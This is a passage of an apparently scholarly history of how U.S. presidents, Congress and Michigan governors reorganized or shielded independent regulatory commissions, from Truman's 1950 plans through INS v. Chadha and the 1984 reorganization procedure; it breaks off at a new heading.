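Truman's Plan No. 21 of 1950 went much further than the plans for the chairmen. It abolished the United States Maritime Commission and moved its functions into the Commerce Department. Roosevelt had put shipping regulation in the same department in 1933, and Congress had taken it out in 1936 by creating the commission, according to a history by the Federal Maritime Commission.

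The commission had two very different jobs: regulating shipping lines and promoting the merchant fleet. The Shipping Act of 1916 let groups of lines (conferences) agree on rates without breaking the antitrust laws. In return, the government was supposed to stop the lines from abusing exporters and importers. To promote the fleet, the commission ran a large business. It owned 2,200 ships, built and chartered others, lent money, trained sailors and subsidized private lines. It had 5,500 employees and spent about $162 million a year.

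Truman argued, in a message published by the Truman Library, that a commission was suited to regulating shipping but not to running the government's shipping programs. The Hoover Commission had called it an "anomaly" for a regulator to manage a huge business outside the president's direction, and two other studies since 1947 had blamed the Maritime Commission's structure for its troubles. Truman had tried strengthening its chairman through a 1949 reorganization plan, and no one in Congress had introduced a resolution against it. Within seven months after that plan took effect, he proposed abolishing the commission.

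Plan No. 21 divided the work as follows:

- A new three-member Federal Maritime Board, inside the Commerce Department, regulated the lines. The plan guaranteed its independence from the secretary in this work.
- The board also decided which companies received subsidies. The secretary could give it general policy guidance but could not change an award.
- The secretary took over the ships, loans, training and the rest through a new Maritime Administration.

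The members had overlapping four-year terms, and no more than two could belong to one party. These rules gave the body fairly good formal protection, but the chairman was its weak point. The president chose the chairman, who also headed the Maritime Administration. The same person was therefore independent of the secretary when ruling on a shipping line's rates, but worked for the secretary when helping that line to prosper. The chairman also supervised the staff that the two bodies shared. Truman presented the sharing as a way to save money, since the same lawyers and ship designers could serve both.

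Senator Ralph Brewster, a Maine Republican, introduced a resolution to veto the plan. He argued that a commission reduced to a unit of the Commerce Department would lose its prestige and its direct contact with the president. At the hearings, McClellan said the main objection was that the board would award subsidies "guided by" the policies of Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer. Sawyer replied that "guided by" did not mean "subject to", and that the board could ignore him. Railroads, shipbuilders and freight forwarders also opposed the plan, partly because they expected it to lead to a single department controlling all transportation.

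The commission's chairman, Philip Fleming, testified in favor of abolishing it. Brewster then read out a letter that Fleming and three colleagues had signed in February, which called the distinction between regulation and promotion "unrealistic and impractical". On the day the plan took effect, Truman nominated Fleming to the new post of under secretary of commerce for transportation.

The commission had few defenders by then. Senator Warren Magnuson, a Washington Democrat, told the Senate that its five members feuded so badly that they sometimes could not meet. On May 19 the resolution against the plan failed, 14 to 59, and five days later the commission ceased to exist.

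Two days before that vote, the Senate had stopped Truman from picking the ICC's chairman, yet it readily let the Maritime Commission be abolished. The Senate did object to some absorptions, and in July it blocked *Reorganization Plan No. 24 of 1950*, which would have moved the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, into the same department. The Maritime Commission seems to have been unprotected mainly because the Senate no longer respected it. A veto that depends on a majority's goodwill gives little help to an agency with a poor reputation, even if that agency is right about something unpopular.

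### Back out of the department

Eleven years later, Kennedy (1961) told Congress in *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan 7 of 1961* that the arrangement had not worked. He wrote that mixing regulation with promotion had diluted responsibility for both, and that regulation had suffered most. Congressional committees had recently uncovered serious violations of the shipping laws. His plan abolished the Federal Maritime Board and gave its regulatory functions to a new five-member Federal Maritime Commission outside any department. It took effect on August 12, 1961.

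Kennedy complained of neglect, not of interference by commerce secretaries in the board's cases. The 1950 guarantee of independence could not prevent neglect, because it barred the secretary from overruling the board but did not require the board to pursue anyone.

*Shipping Regulation and the Federal Maritime Commission, Pt. I* (Gordon, 1969) cites figures that show the extent of that neglect. From 1916 to 1959, the government imposed no penalties under the criminal provisions of the Shipping Act, and its regulators reported only 127 proceedings under the main sections on foreign trade, about half of which led to an order. The new commission passed that total within eight years.

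The Commerce Department can't explain all of the figures, because they cover more than four decades and the department was in charge for only some of them. Shipping regulation was also feeble under the independent Shipping Board and Maritime Commission. The old agencies either had the job of helping the industry they regulated or had close ties to an agency that did. That fits Kennedy's explanation better than a simple account based on the loss and return of independence.

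There are signs that the board had come to share the shipping lines' views. Some conferences used "dual-rate" contracts, which gave lower rates to exporters who promised to use only the conference's ships. In *Federal Maritime Board v. Isbrandtsen* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled against one such arrangement because it was a means of stifling outside competition. Witnesses for the board then joined the lines in telling Congress that the contracts were essential to the conference system. But some exporters' groups agreed, so the board was not simply speaking for the lines. The Justice Department opposed the contracts.

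Congress also amended the Shipping Act in 1961, after long investigations by two House committees, and Gordon attributes much of the later activity to pressure from Congress. Moving the regulator out of the department probably helped, since the new commissioners no longer had subsidies to award or a fleet to promote, but it is impossible to separate the effect of the move from that of the other changes.

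Gordon doubted that the burst of activity was worthwhile. It led to long lawsuits and protests from the major maritime powers, and some governments forbade their shipping lines to obey the commission's demands for documents kept abroad. An independent regulator may be more active without having better judgment, and the number of cases it opens measures only its activity.

The reversal was also incomplete. Regulation regained its independence in 1961, but decisions on subsidies to shipping lines lost what independence they still had. Truman's board had made the final decision on each subsidy, and Kennedy gave that power to the secretary of commerce so that one official would be accountable for the whole program.

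### The EPA and the Ash Council

In 1970, President Nixon used the plan that created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to take a single function from the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission, which Congress broke up in 1974, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The plan transferred to the EPA the commission's power to set general limits on radiation in the environment beyond the boundaries of nuclear sites. The commission kept its licensing power and remained responsible for making its licensees meet the limits.

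The transfer was small and there was a good argument for it, since an agency that promotes reactors is a poor choice to decide how much radiation the public should accept. This partial transfer left the commissioners their offices and most of their duties, but on this one question they now had to apply a standard chosen by the EPA's administrator, whom the president could dismiss at will.

A year later an advisory council appointed by Nixon and led by the businessman Roy Ash proposed replacing most of the major commissions with agencies under single administrators who would serve at the president's pleasure. One administrator would have regulated railroads, airlines and shipping, and others would have replaced the members of the SEC and the Federal Power Commission. The council would have split the FTC, giving consumer protection to an administrator and antitrust to a small board. A new administrative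 court would have reviewed the agencies' decisions. Only the FCC would have kept roughly its existing form, because the council was wary of giving one presidential appointee power over broadcasting.

The Ash Council complained that groups decide slowly and let each member avoid blame. Landis and the Hoover Commission had said much the same, but they had wanted a stronger chairman, whereas the council wanted a single administrator. It made an exception for the FCC because of its role in broadcasting. The council would have had no reason to do this if it thought a single administrator was always better, so it evidently accepted that in some fields the danger of political control outweighs the gain in speed. Its critics could ask why securities or antitrust enforcement should not be among those fields.

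Nixon could probably have attempted much of this by reorganization plan, since the 1949 Act still exempted no commission. The new court would have needed a statute. He submitted no such plan, and Congress did not enact the proposal.

### The 1977 ban

Congress renewed the 1949 Act seven times, usually adding restrictions. Moe traces each new limit to what a majority in Congress saw as an abuse of the previous version. From 1964, for example, presidents could no longer use plans to create cabinet departments. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House committee in charge of the law, objected to the whole procedure, arguing that it let the president make law without the approval of both houses.

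The authority lapsed in April 1973, and President Carter asked Congress to renew it when he took office in 1977. Brooks won a provision requiring members to introduce a resolution of disapproval against every plan, which made it harder for a plan to take effect unexamined. Congress also protected the commissions for the first time since the 1945 Act expired. Under the Reorganization Act of 1977, no plan could abolish or transfer an "independent regulatory agency, or all the functions thereof", or merge two such agencies.

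The ban covered a class of agencies, so commissions no longer had to be listed by name to be protected. It would have blocked a repeat of Truman's Plan No. 21, and it prevented presidents from using reorganization plans to carry out most of the Ash Council's scheme. The protection did not depend on a commission's popularity when a plan was submitted.

But the 1977 Act's wording was weaker than that of the 1939 act, which had protected "all or any of the functions" of the agencies on its list. The 1977 Act protected only "all", so a president could still propose moving some of a commission's functions to a department as long as the commission kept others. There was no minimum for what it had to keep. The act forbade plans to abolish an enforcement function, but moving one to another agency would not abolish it. A plan could therefore have given a commission's power to bring cases to a department,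 leaving the commission to judge only the cases a cabinet secretary chose to send it. The Brownlow Committee had proposed a similar arrangement for the commissions in 1937.

The ban also protected only regulatory agencies, so in 1978 Carter could use a plan to divide the Civil Service Commission, which managed federal employment. A single director took over personnel management, and a renamed board kept hearing employees' appeals. Roosevelt had wanted a single civil service administrator forty years earlier, but his bill died in the House.

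Presidents could still use reorganization plans to make internal changes at regulatory commissions. In 1980, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Carter submitted the most recent reorganization plan from any president. It strengthened the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and authorized the chairman to act for the whole commission in an emergency.

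## 1974 to 2015: commissions absorbed by acts of Congress and by state governors

The 1977 ban applied only to reorganization plans. Congress could still abolish a commission, or move it into a department, by ordinary statute, and it used one later that year to replace the Federal Power Commission. A commission's supporters can bargain more over a statute than over a plan, because they can amend it. If they cannot stop an absorption, they can at least write limits on the department's control into the text. In Michigan, where the constitution gives the governor a permanent power to reorganize, legislators can only accept or reject an order.

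### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission ran the government's nuclear program, including its weapons work, and also licensed private reactors. To manage the conflict between these jobs, it moved its regulators to separate offices in 1963. It lost one function to the EPA in 1970, and in 1973 it asked Congress to separate its licensing work from the rest by law. By then it had lost much of its standing with Congress and the public.

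President Ford signed the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* on October 11. Congress gave "more efficient management" as the act's purpose. The act abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and divided its work between two new agencies. The five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, under a single administrator, took over the programs. Both opened on January 19, 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department.

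The research administration lasted less than three years before becoming part of the new Department of Energy on October 1, 1977. Its military functions also moved to the department, under an assistant secretary, according to notes to Title 42 of the U.S. Code.

The split benefited the regulator, which no longer had to promote reactors and gained a new source of information. According to ELR's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, the act requires a director of a nuclear firm who learns of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard to report it to the commission. Anyone who knowingly fails to do so faces a civil penalty.

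But control of the nuclear program passed from five commissioners with fixed terms to one administrator, and then to a cabinet secretary. Congress evidently thought that independence was necessary for licensing reactors but not for running the government's program. A reasonable argument for this is that voters hold presidents responsible for weapons and research. After 1977, though, a president could change the program's direction just by instructing the secretary.

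### FERC inside the Energy Department

*Public Law 95-91* (1977), which created the Energy Department, also replaced the Federal Power Commission with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC received the main regulatory functions, which were licensing hydroelectric dams, regulating electricity and natural gas rates, and approving gas pipelines. The Secretary of Energy received the rest, including the power to order emergency connections between power systems and to decide which customers should lose gas first in a shortage. FERC could regulate imports and exports of gas and electricity only if the secretary assigned it that work.

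*42 USC 7171* places FERC "within the Department" but describes it as "an independent regulatory commission". It has five members, no more than three from one party, and the president chooses the chairman. Congress extended their terms from four years to five in 1990. The statute gave members the same removal protection as FTC commissioners.

Under the clause most important to FERC's independence, its members and staff, in doing their work, "shall not be responsible to or subject to the supervision or direction of" any official in "any other part of the Department". The secretary therefore cannot tell a commissioner how to vote or a staff engineer or lawyer what to recommend. The Civil Aeronautics Board's staff had lacked this protection inside the Commerce Department. FERC's chairman hires and supervises its staff, and the secretary must provide whatever support the commission decides it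 needs.

The clause restricts only the department. It does not stop the president or White House staff from giving FERC instructions, so the commissioners had to rely on their removal protection to resist any such instructions.

Other clauses deal with particular ways in which a secretary might try to control the commission:

- FERC's decisions are final, and the secretary cannot review them. A company that loses must go to court.
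- The secretary can propose a rule on a subject FERC regulates and set a reasonable deadline for a decision, but only FERC can adopt the rule.
- If the secretary proposes a rule under certain powers inherited from other agencies, FERC can require its referral if the rule may significantly affect FERC's own work. The secretary can then issue it only in a form that FERC has accepted.
- The secretary can take part in any FERC case, but has to follow the same procedural rules as other parties.
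- The secretary's annual budget request must show Congress how much FERC had asked for.
- FERC counts as an independent regulatory agency under the reorganization law, so the 1977 ban on absorbing commissions covered it. Without this clause, a president could have argued that a body already inside a department was not independent.

In an emergency, however, the president could direct the secretary to take sole charge of certain oil rules that would otherwise have gone to FERC. Those rules still had to go before both houses of Congress.

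In the best-known test of these clauses, Energy Secretary Rick Perry proposed a rule in September 2017. It would have required some electricity markets to cover the costs of power plants that kept 90 days of fuel on site, mainly coal and nuclear plants. All five FERC commissioners, including four appointed by President Trump, rejected it in January 2018. Perry could put the subject on FERC's agenda and make the commission decide quickly, but he could not adopt the rule himself.

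This is good evidence that the clauses could stop a secretary, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a president insisted, because Trump did not try to remove any of the commissioners over the vote.

FERC's place in the Energy Department did not make it hard to separate, either. The Reagan Library holds a draft bill to close the department and divide its work among four other departments and an independent FERC. Congress never closed the department, but the drafters evidently thought FERC could operate outside one.

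### The end of the Interstate Commerce Commission

Congress had repeatedly shielded the Interstate Commerce Commission from presidential reorganization plans, but it abolished the commission in a one-sentence section of the *ICC Termination Act of 1995*, which took effect on January 1, 1996.

By then the commission had much less to do, because Congress had been removing controls on transportation prices. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980, for example, gave railroads much more freedom to set their own rates. Congress divided the remaining work, according to testimony by Morgan (1998), who chaired the commission's successor, the Surface Transportation Board. The board received the main railroad cases and some others, and trucking licenses went to the Federal Highway Administration, part of the Transportation Department. The resources available for the board's work fell by about 70 percent.

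The board was also inside the Transportation Department, but under *49 USC 701*, as it stood before 2015, its three members had five-year terms, protection from removal and a limit on how many could belong to one party. The old commission's members moved to the board for the rest of their terms, so the president could not use the change to replace them all at once. Congress protected the members and staff from departmental supervision in almost the same words it had used for FERC, and again extended the ban on absorption by reorganization plan to the new body.

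Congress gave trucking licensing no such protection. A company that wanted a license now applied to an agency whose head worked for the transportation secretary, rather than to an independent commission.

The board's powers were limited in another way. It could open a formal investigation of a railroad's possible violations only if someone complained. It could still hold hearings and demand information. In 2014, after a record harvest and a hard winter had overloaded the railroads, the board used those powers:

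- In April it held a public hearing and ordered two railroads, BNSF and Canadian Pacific, to explain how they would deliver fertilizer to farmers.
- In June it ordered both to report weekly on grain shipments.
- In October it required weekly performance reports from all the largest railroads.

The number of overdue grain cars at BNSF fell from 6,166 in October 2014 to 550 the following April. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Surface Transportation Board Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2015), a report on the bill that would free the board from the Department of Transportation, cautioned that part of the fall was seasonal. BNSF had also invested about $5.5 billion in its network in 2014. The board was active, but its response to the delays did little to test its independence, because senators wanted it to act and one of its new reporting requirements followed a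 request from Senator John Thune.

The Senate committee described the board as "decisionally independent" but "administratively housed" in the department. The *Surface Transportation Board Reauthorization Act of 2015* ended that arrangement on December 18, 2015. It made the board an "independent establishment" and increased its membership from three to five. It also let the board investigate problems of national or regional significance on its own initiative, but required it to finish each investigation within a year.

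Congress removed the clause against departmental supervision because the board no longer belonged to a department. It also barred all federal officers and agencies, including the president's budget office and the Transportation Department, from requiring the board to get approval for its budget requests or testimony before sending them to Congress. FERC's statute is weaker. It requires FERC to send Congress a copy of any testimony or legislative proposal that it submits to the energy secretary or the White House, but does not forbid either of them to demand changes.

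In a Surface Transportation Board (2015) press release, the board's chairman announced that the act had made it "wholly independent". The board already made its own decisions, so in practice the act mainly changed its administration and gave it a new power to investigate. Unlike the shipping regulator in 1961, the rail board had no record of neglect when it left its department.

### Michigan's power to reorganize by order

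Governors of Michigan can make reorganizations by executive order that a president would need Congress to make. The idea came partly from the federal government. A state committee created in 1949, sometimes called the "little Hoover commission", recommended that governors be able to propose reorganizations, and a 1958 law adopted the idea but let either house of the legislature block a proposal, according to the Michigan Legislature (2011).

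Michigan's constitution of 1963 gave governors a stronger version of this power. They may reorganize the executive branch or move functions between its units. If a change needs the force of law, the governor submits an order to the legislature, which can stop it only if both houses vote against it within 60 days of a regular session. Congress had used a similar two-house rule in 1939, but only for a limited time and with many agencies exempt. The Michigan governors' power does not expire, and its original exemptions covered only the governor, the lieutenant governor and the governing bodies of universities.

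Delegates to the constitutional convention had argued about whether one house should be enough to block an order. One delegate, Hutchinson, warned that a governor who disliked how a department did a job, but found it politically unwise to dismiss its head, might move the job "someplace else". Opponents of a one-house veto replied that every agency had protectors in the legislature who would trade votes to save it. The convention kept the two-house rule and rejected a proposal to require two-thirds of each house.

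### *House Speaker v. Governor*

In November 1991 Governor John Engler issued an order replacing Michigan's Department of Natural Resources with a new department of the same name. He abolished 18 natural resources boards and commissions that the legislature had set up, and gave their powers to the department's director. The director also received the department's authority to grant permits and write rules.

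The Commission of Natural Resources remained head of the department and still appointed the director. Its members had previously elected their own chairman, but under the order the governor chose one, who served at the governor's pleasure. The commission therefore kept more independence than the 18 boards, but it too lost some.

The speaker of the state House, other legislators and two conservation groups sued. A trial court blocked the order, and the Michigan Court of Appeals upheld that decision in *House Speaker v. Governor* (1992). The majority accepted that governors could move functions between existing bodies, but not that they could create a new department. Judge Reilly dissented, arguing that a statute could not limit a power that the constitution had granted.

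The Michigan Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in *House Speaker v. Governor* (1993). Justice Brickley wrote that the constitution allowed changes to "the organization of the executive branch" as well as transfers of functions, and that creating a new department was such a change. The convention's refusal to let one house block an order supported this broad interpretation. Opponents argued that Engler had taken power from the legislature, but Brickley answered that the constitution had expressly given governors a share of that power.

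The ruling left little room for the legislature to protect a board by statute. Brickley held that the governor's reorganization powers were "equal to the Legislature's" and that only a legislative veto could stop a valid reorganization. A 1965 statute, the Executive Organization Act, had set out three ways to transfer a body into a department:

- A Type I transfer let the body keep making rules, granting licenses and deciding cases independently, while the department's head controlled its budget and purchasing.
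- A Type II transfer gave the body's powers and staff to the department.
- A Type III transfer abolished the body and gave its powers to the department.

Brickley said governors should use these categories but did not have to. A governor could issue an order replacing even the strongest Type I protections in a board's statute, unless both houses objected.

Two years later, in *Morris v. Governor* (1995), the Michigan Court of Appeals followed this ruling and upheld Engler's reorganization of the state's Employment Security Commission. The Michigan Legislature (2021) counts more than 100 reorganization orders during Engler's time in office, from 1991 to 2002.

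### *Straus v. Governor*

The State Board of Education looked safer than the natural resources boards because the constitution created it. Voters elected its eight members, and the constitution gave them "leadership and general supervision" over public education below the university level. The board appointed the superintendent of public instruction, who carried out its policies.

In December 1996 Engler issued two orders moving much of the board's work to the superintendent. The superintendent replaced the board as head of the education department, took over its administrative powers under about 100 sections of state law, and gained its power to write rules under about 39 more. The board kept its policymaking powers under about 36 sections. Engler argued that a department runs more efficiently under a single executive, and that the change would free the board to concentrate on policy. He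 also expected the department to lose up to a tenth of its staff to early retirement.

Four of the board's members sued. The trial court sided with them, but in *Straus v. Governor* (1999) the Michigan Supreme Court upheld both orders, 5 to 2, by adopting an appeals court opinion as its own. The majority said Engler could not alter powers that came from the constitution, but found that he had moved only powers that came from statutes. The legislature could have given those powers to the superintendent, so the governor could do so by order.

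The majority thought the board kept ultimate control because it still set policy and appointed the superintendent. If a superintendent later interfered with the board's constitutional role, board members could bring another case.

Justice Cavanagh, who had joined the unanimous ruling in 1993, dissented in part. Justice Marilyn Kelly, who had written the appeals court's 1992 opinion against Engler, joined him. They agreed that the board belonged to the executive branch and that governors could reorganize that branch. But they argued that nobody could lead and supervise public education without running the department that administered it.

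Cavanagh relied heavily on the constitution's history. Earlier constitutions had put the superintendent in charge of public instruction, and the 1963 convention had deliberately given that job to the board. Delegates had also rejected proposals to let voters or the governor choose the superintendent. In Cavanagh's view, the legislature could give work to the department, but only the board could decide what to delegate to the superintendent. Engler's orders included a promise not to reduce the board's constitutional authority, but Cavanagh thought this made no difference if the orders reduced it in fact.

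The majority had a good answer on the statutory powers. The members' own lawyer had appeared to concede that the legislature could repeal those powers, and it is hard to see why repealing them would be allowed but moving them would not. Cavanagh was more convincing about the effect on the board. When the majority let the members sue, it acknowledged that a board split four to four could previously block action. Under the orders, a tied board could no longer do so, because the superintendent could act unless a majority of the board directed otherwise.

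The dispute over the board's role has continued. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *State Board of Ed seeks 'constitutional clarity'* reports that when Governor Gretchen Whitmer created another education department by order, the board asked the state attorney general for an opinion on whether this was constitutional.

### Which protections worked inside a department

| Original body | Functions that stayed with an independent body | Functions that moved to a department or a single official |
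|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1974 | Nuclear licensing and regulation | Research, reactor and weapons programs |
| Federal Power Commission, 1977 | Electricity and gas rates, dams and pipelines | Emergency connections and priorities in gas shortages |
| Interstate Commerce Commission, 1995 | Main railroad cases | Trucking licenses |
| Michigan's 18 natural resources boards, 1991 | None | All their powers |
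| Michigan's State Board of Education, 1996 | Education policy and choice of superintendent | Management of the department and much rulemaking |

FERC and the Surface Transportation Board kept their independence from the departments that housed them mainly because Congress protected their staff as well as their members and gave them the final decision in their cases. Their budget clauses gave them less protection. A secretary could still recommend a smaller budget, but had to let Congress see the original request.

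The larger difference was that only Congress could remove FERC's statutory protections, whereas a Michigan governor could remove a board's protections by an order that stood unless both houses of the legislature rejected it. The education board kept its constitutional powers, but the majority interpreted them narrowly.

In 2018, Michigan's voters created an independent commission to draw election districts and used more explicit wording to protect it. They amended the reorganization clause of the Michigan Constitution itself so that the governor could not use that clause to alter the commission's powers.

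## 1983 to 2018: the Chadha ruling and the lapse of reorganization authority

In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in INS v. Chadha that Congress could not give itself a legislative veto by statute. The US Constitution has no clause like Michigan's, which lets the legislature cancel a governor's reorganization order by a vote of both houses. Nearly every version of federal reorganization authority had relied on a legislative veto, so the ruling also cast doubt on every plan that had taken effect because Congress had not objected. In 1984 Congress ratified the old plans and wrote a new procedure for future ones, but no president has used it.

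### *INS v. Chadha*

Jagdish Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, came to the United States as a student in 1966 and stayed after his visa expired in 1972. The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) moved to deport him. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended the deportation because Chadha had lived in the country for seven years, had good character and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. The INS had to report such suspensions to Congress, and either house could cancel one by passing a resolution.

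In December 1975, a week before the deadline, Representative Joshua Eilberg introduced a resolution to cancel six of the 340 suspensions of deportation his committee had reviewed, including Chadha's. The House passed it four days later without debate, a recorded vote or a printed copy of the text. The Senate and the president had no say. Chadha went to court, and the INS agreed with him that the veto was unconstitutional, which left the House and Senate to defend it.

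In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 for Chadha. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that the House's vote was an act of lawmaking because it changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress, namely Chadha and the attorney general. To make law, the Constitution requires both houses to pass a measure and present it to the president, whose veto they can override with a two-thirds vote in each house. The Constitution lets one house act alone in only four matters (bringing impeachments, trying them, confirming appointments and approving treaties), and Burger declined to infer another exception.

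Justice Powell agreed with the result but would have ruled on narrower grounds. He thought the House had acted like a court by judging whether six particular people met a legal test. Vetoes of reorganization plans might have survived on that view, since choosing which agency enforces a law does not decide any individual's case.

Justice White dissented, pointing out that the ruling would invalidate vetoes in nearly 200 statutes. His first example was the reorganization acts, under which presidents had submitted 115 plans and Congress had rejected 23. White saw the veto as a fair bargain in which Congress delegated broad power and kept a check on its use. He also suggested that if neither house objected to a proposal, both had in effect approved it. Burger answered that Congress could not enact the executive's proposals "by mere silence". The two were arguing about deportation, but Burger's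 answer is more damaging to reorganization plans, because a plan that Congress did not veto changed the law.

The ruling also weakened Congress's control over the commissions. In 1980 Congress had given itself a two-house veto over the FTC's rules. Within weeks of *Chadha*, the Supreme Court affirmed decisions striking down that veto and another over rules made by FERC, the energy regulator.

### The challenges to the EEOC

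The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal laws against job discrimination. President Carter's first reorganization plan of 1978 moved enforcement of the laws requiring equal pay for men and women and forbidding age discrimination from the Labor Department to the EEOC. The plan took effect because the House heavily defeated a resolution against it and the Senate never voted on one.

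After *Chadha*, several employers that the EEOC was suing or investigating argued that it had no authority over them. They reasoned that the veto clause in the Reorganization Act of 1977 was void, and that the rest of the act was void too because Congress would never have passed it without the clause. If so, Carter's plan was also void, and the Labor Department still held the power to sue. In their view, it did not matter that neither house had vetoed the plan, because the act that authorized it was invalid.

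The weakest part of the argument was the claim that the rest of the act could not survive without the veto clause, a question lawyers call severability. The immigration statute in *Chadha* had a clause preserving the rest of the law if a court struck down one part, but the 1977 Act did not. Striking down only the veto clause would also have given the president more power than Congress intended, because his plans would have become law after 60 days unless Congress passed an ordinary statute to block them, which he could veto.

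Courts disagreed about this for a year. A federal judge in Mississippi held the entire act unconstitutional in a case against the insurer Allstate. The EEOC appealed directly to the Supreme Court, which dismissed the appeal for lack of jurisdiction in *E.E.O.C. v. Allstate Ins. Co* (1984), with Burger and Justice O'Connor dissenting. The Justice Department (1984) had told the Court in a memorandum that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, had found the veto severable and the EEOC's authority intact. The Sixth Circuit agreed in *Muller Optical Company v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*. According to *EEOC v. Ingersoll Johnson Steel Co* (1984), a federal district court decision from southern Indiana, a Missouri court simply adopted the trial court's reasoning in *Muller Optical*, and a New York court put its case on hold.

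In August 1984 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit sided with the employers in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. CBS, Inc* (1984), relying on what Congress had said about the reorganization bill in 1977. Philip Kurland, a law professor, had warned a House subcommittee that the bill would "stand the Constitution on its head", because the president would write the law and Congress would hold the veto. The committee knew the risk and thought it "worth taking". In its report, it called the veto the bill's "key provision", and Representative Robert Drinan of Massachusetts noted that the bill intentionally had no clause to preserve the rest of the law if the veto were struck down.

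The EEOC also argued that Congress had since approved the transfer by giving the agency money to enforce the age discrimination law. The Second Circuit rejected this argument too, reasoning that members voting on a budget do not check the legal origin of every program in it. The only other evidence of approval was a passing mention of the plan on page 114 of a 117-page civil service law.

The Second Circuit seems to have understood the Congress of 1977 better than the Fifth did. That Congress had required a resolution against every plan so that none would take effect unexamined. It is hard to believe that it would have let a president reorganize agencies if it could stop him only by passing a law he could veto. But the ruling put in doubt the 180 lawsuits the EEOC had pending under the two laws, and the same reasoning threatened earlier plans, including those that created the EPA and let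 presidents choose the FTC's chairman. The court suspended its judgment until December 31 to give Congress time to act.

Congress passed *Public Law 98-532* (1984) in about five weeks, and President Reagan signed it on October 19. The law is two sentences long. The first ratifies "as law each reorganization plan" that the government had carried out under the 1977 Act or any earlier reorganization statute. The second treats everything officials had done under those plans as done under a reorganization that Congress had expressly approved.

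Westinghouse, which the EEOC had sued over women's pay, argued that Congress could not repair an existing lawsuit. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit disagreed in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Westinghouse Electric Corp* (1985), reasoning that the company had always owed women equal pay and Congress had only settled which agency could enforce the duty. The court added in a footnote that Congress's quick ratification of past reorganizations in 1984 suggested the veto had been severable all along. That does not follow, because Congress was deciding whether to keep reorganizations it already knew, a much easier choice than letting a president write new ones without a veto.

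### The 1984 procedure

Congress still had to replace the veto for future plans, and did so in the *Reorganization Act Amendments of 1984*, which Reagan signed on November 8. A plan would now take effect only if both houses passed a joint resolution of approval and the president signed it, whereas before it took effect unless one house objected. Representative Jack Brooks, who had long objected to the veto procedure, had proposed much the same requirement in 1977 and lost.

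The procedure runs as follows:

1. The president sends a plan to both houses on the same day, while each is in session. It can deal with only one subject, and no more than three plans can be before Congress at once. The president's message must cite the legal authority for any function the plan would abolish, estimate the effect on spending and give a timetable for carrying out the change. Congress added the timetable, Moe explains, because auditors had found that agencies reorganized under Carter lacked staff, money and office space in their first year.
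2. By the next day of session, the chairman of the responsible committee in each house introduces a resolution approving the plan, or chooses another member to do it. The statute fixes the wording.
3. The president can amend the plan during the first 60 days, unless either committee has already voted to send the resolution to the floor. The president can withdraw the plan until day 90. Members of Congress cannot amend it at all.
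4. Each committee has 75 days to make a recommendation. If it does nothing, the resolution goes to the floor anyway.
5. Any member can then move to take up the resolution. The motion allows no debate, and if it fails, members can try again. Debate on the resolution lasts at most ten hours, divided equally between the two sides, and the final vote follows immediately.
6. Both houses must pass the resolution within 90 days of receiving the plan. If either has not acted by then, the plan fails.
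7. The president signs the resolution and the plan becomes law.

The 90 days are days of "continuous session", which exclude any break of more than three days, so the period could last well beyond three months.

The fast-track procedure does not guarantee a vote on the plan itself. A member can force a vote on whether to take up the plan, but a majority can refuse. Each house also kept its constitutional right to change these rules at any time, so the Senate can drop the ten-hour limit.

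Only the president can amend a plan, so a senator who likes most of it has to persuade the White House to change the rest. Wavering members therefore have some bargaining power in the first 60 days and hardly any afterwards.

### What a plan may do to a commission

Sections 903 and 905 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code set out what a reorganization plan may contain. They remain in the Code, although the reorganization authority has expired. The House Manual's *Statutory Legislative Procedures* still includes them because other laws have borrowed the procedure.

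Under Section 903, a plan can transfer all or part of an agency or its functions to another agency. It can also merge agencies, let an officer delegate work, and abolish an agency that has no functions left. A plan can abolish functions too, except enforcement functions and programs that Congress set up by statute.

Section 905 restricts what a reorganization plan can do. In 1984 Congress kept the 1977 ban on abolishing, transferring or merging commissions, and added a ban on creating any new agency outside the existing departments and independent agencies (U.S. Code, *Limitation on powers*, 2021). A plan also cannot create or rename a department, give an agency a power the law does not already authorize, or extend the term of an office.

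The ban covers only a transfer of all a commission's functions, so a president might try to empty a commission through several plans that each move part of its work. Section 905 also forbids plans that have the *effect* of transferring all the functions, so the plan that transferred the last function would be unlawful. But a plan that left the commissioners a single minor duty would arguably comply.

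The chapter also never defines "independent regulatory agency", the term for the bodies the ban protects. FERC and the Surface Transportation Board avoid this problem because their statutes gave them that status. A body whose statute did not specify its status would have to argue that it was both independent and regulatory.

Under *Title 5, Chapter 9* of the U.S. Code, a commission's existing rules and orders stay in force after a reorganization transfers its functions, and whoever receives a function can exercise it. A department that took over a commission's power to license companies, for example, would immediately inherit its licenses and rules.

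### Why nobody used it

The 1984 amendments applied only to plans that reached Congress by December 31, 1984. Reagan signed them on November 8, less than eight weeks before that deadline. According to the *Calendars of the United States House of Representatives and History of Legislation* (1984), Congress had already adjourned on October 12, and a president can deliver a plan to a house only while it is in session. Reagan therefore could not have used his new authority without calling Congress back into session.

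The deadline was reasonable when the House passed the bill on April 10, because more than eight months remained. The Senate did not pass it until October 11, in the last hours of the session. By then the amendments mainly served to put into law a constitutional procedure that a later Congress could revive.

Congress made one small exception to the expired deadline in a 1995 law that let President Clinton submit a plan for the Transportation Department's surface transportation work, but he did not submit one.

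### How many opponents it takes

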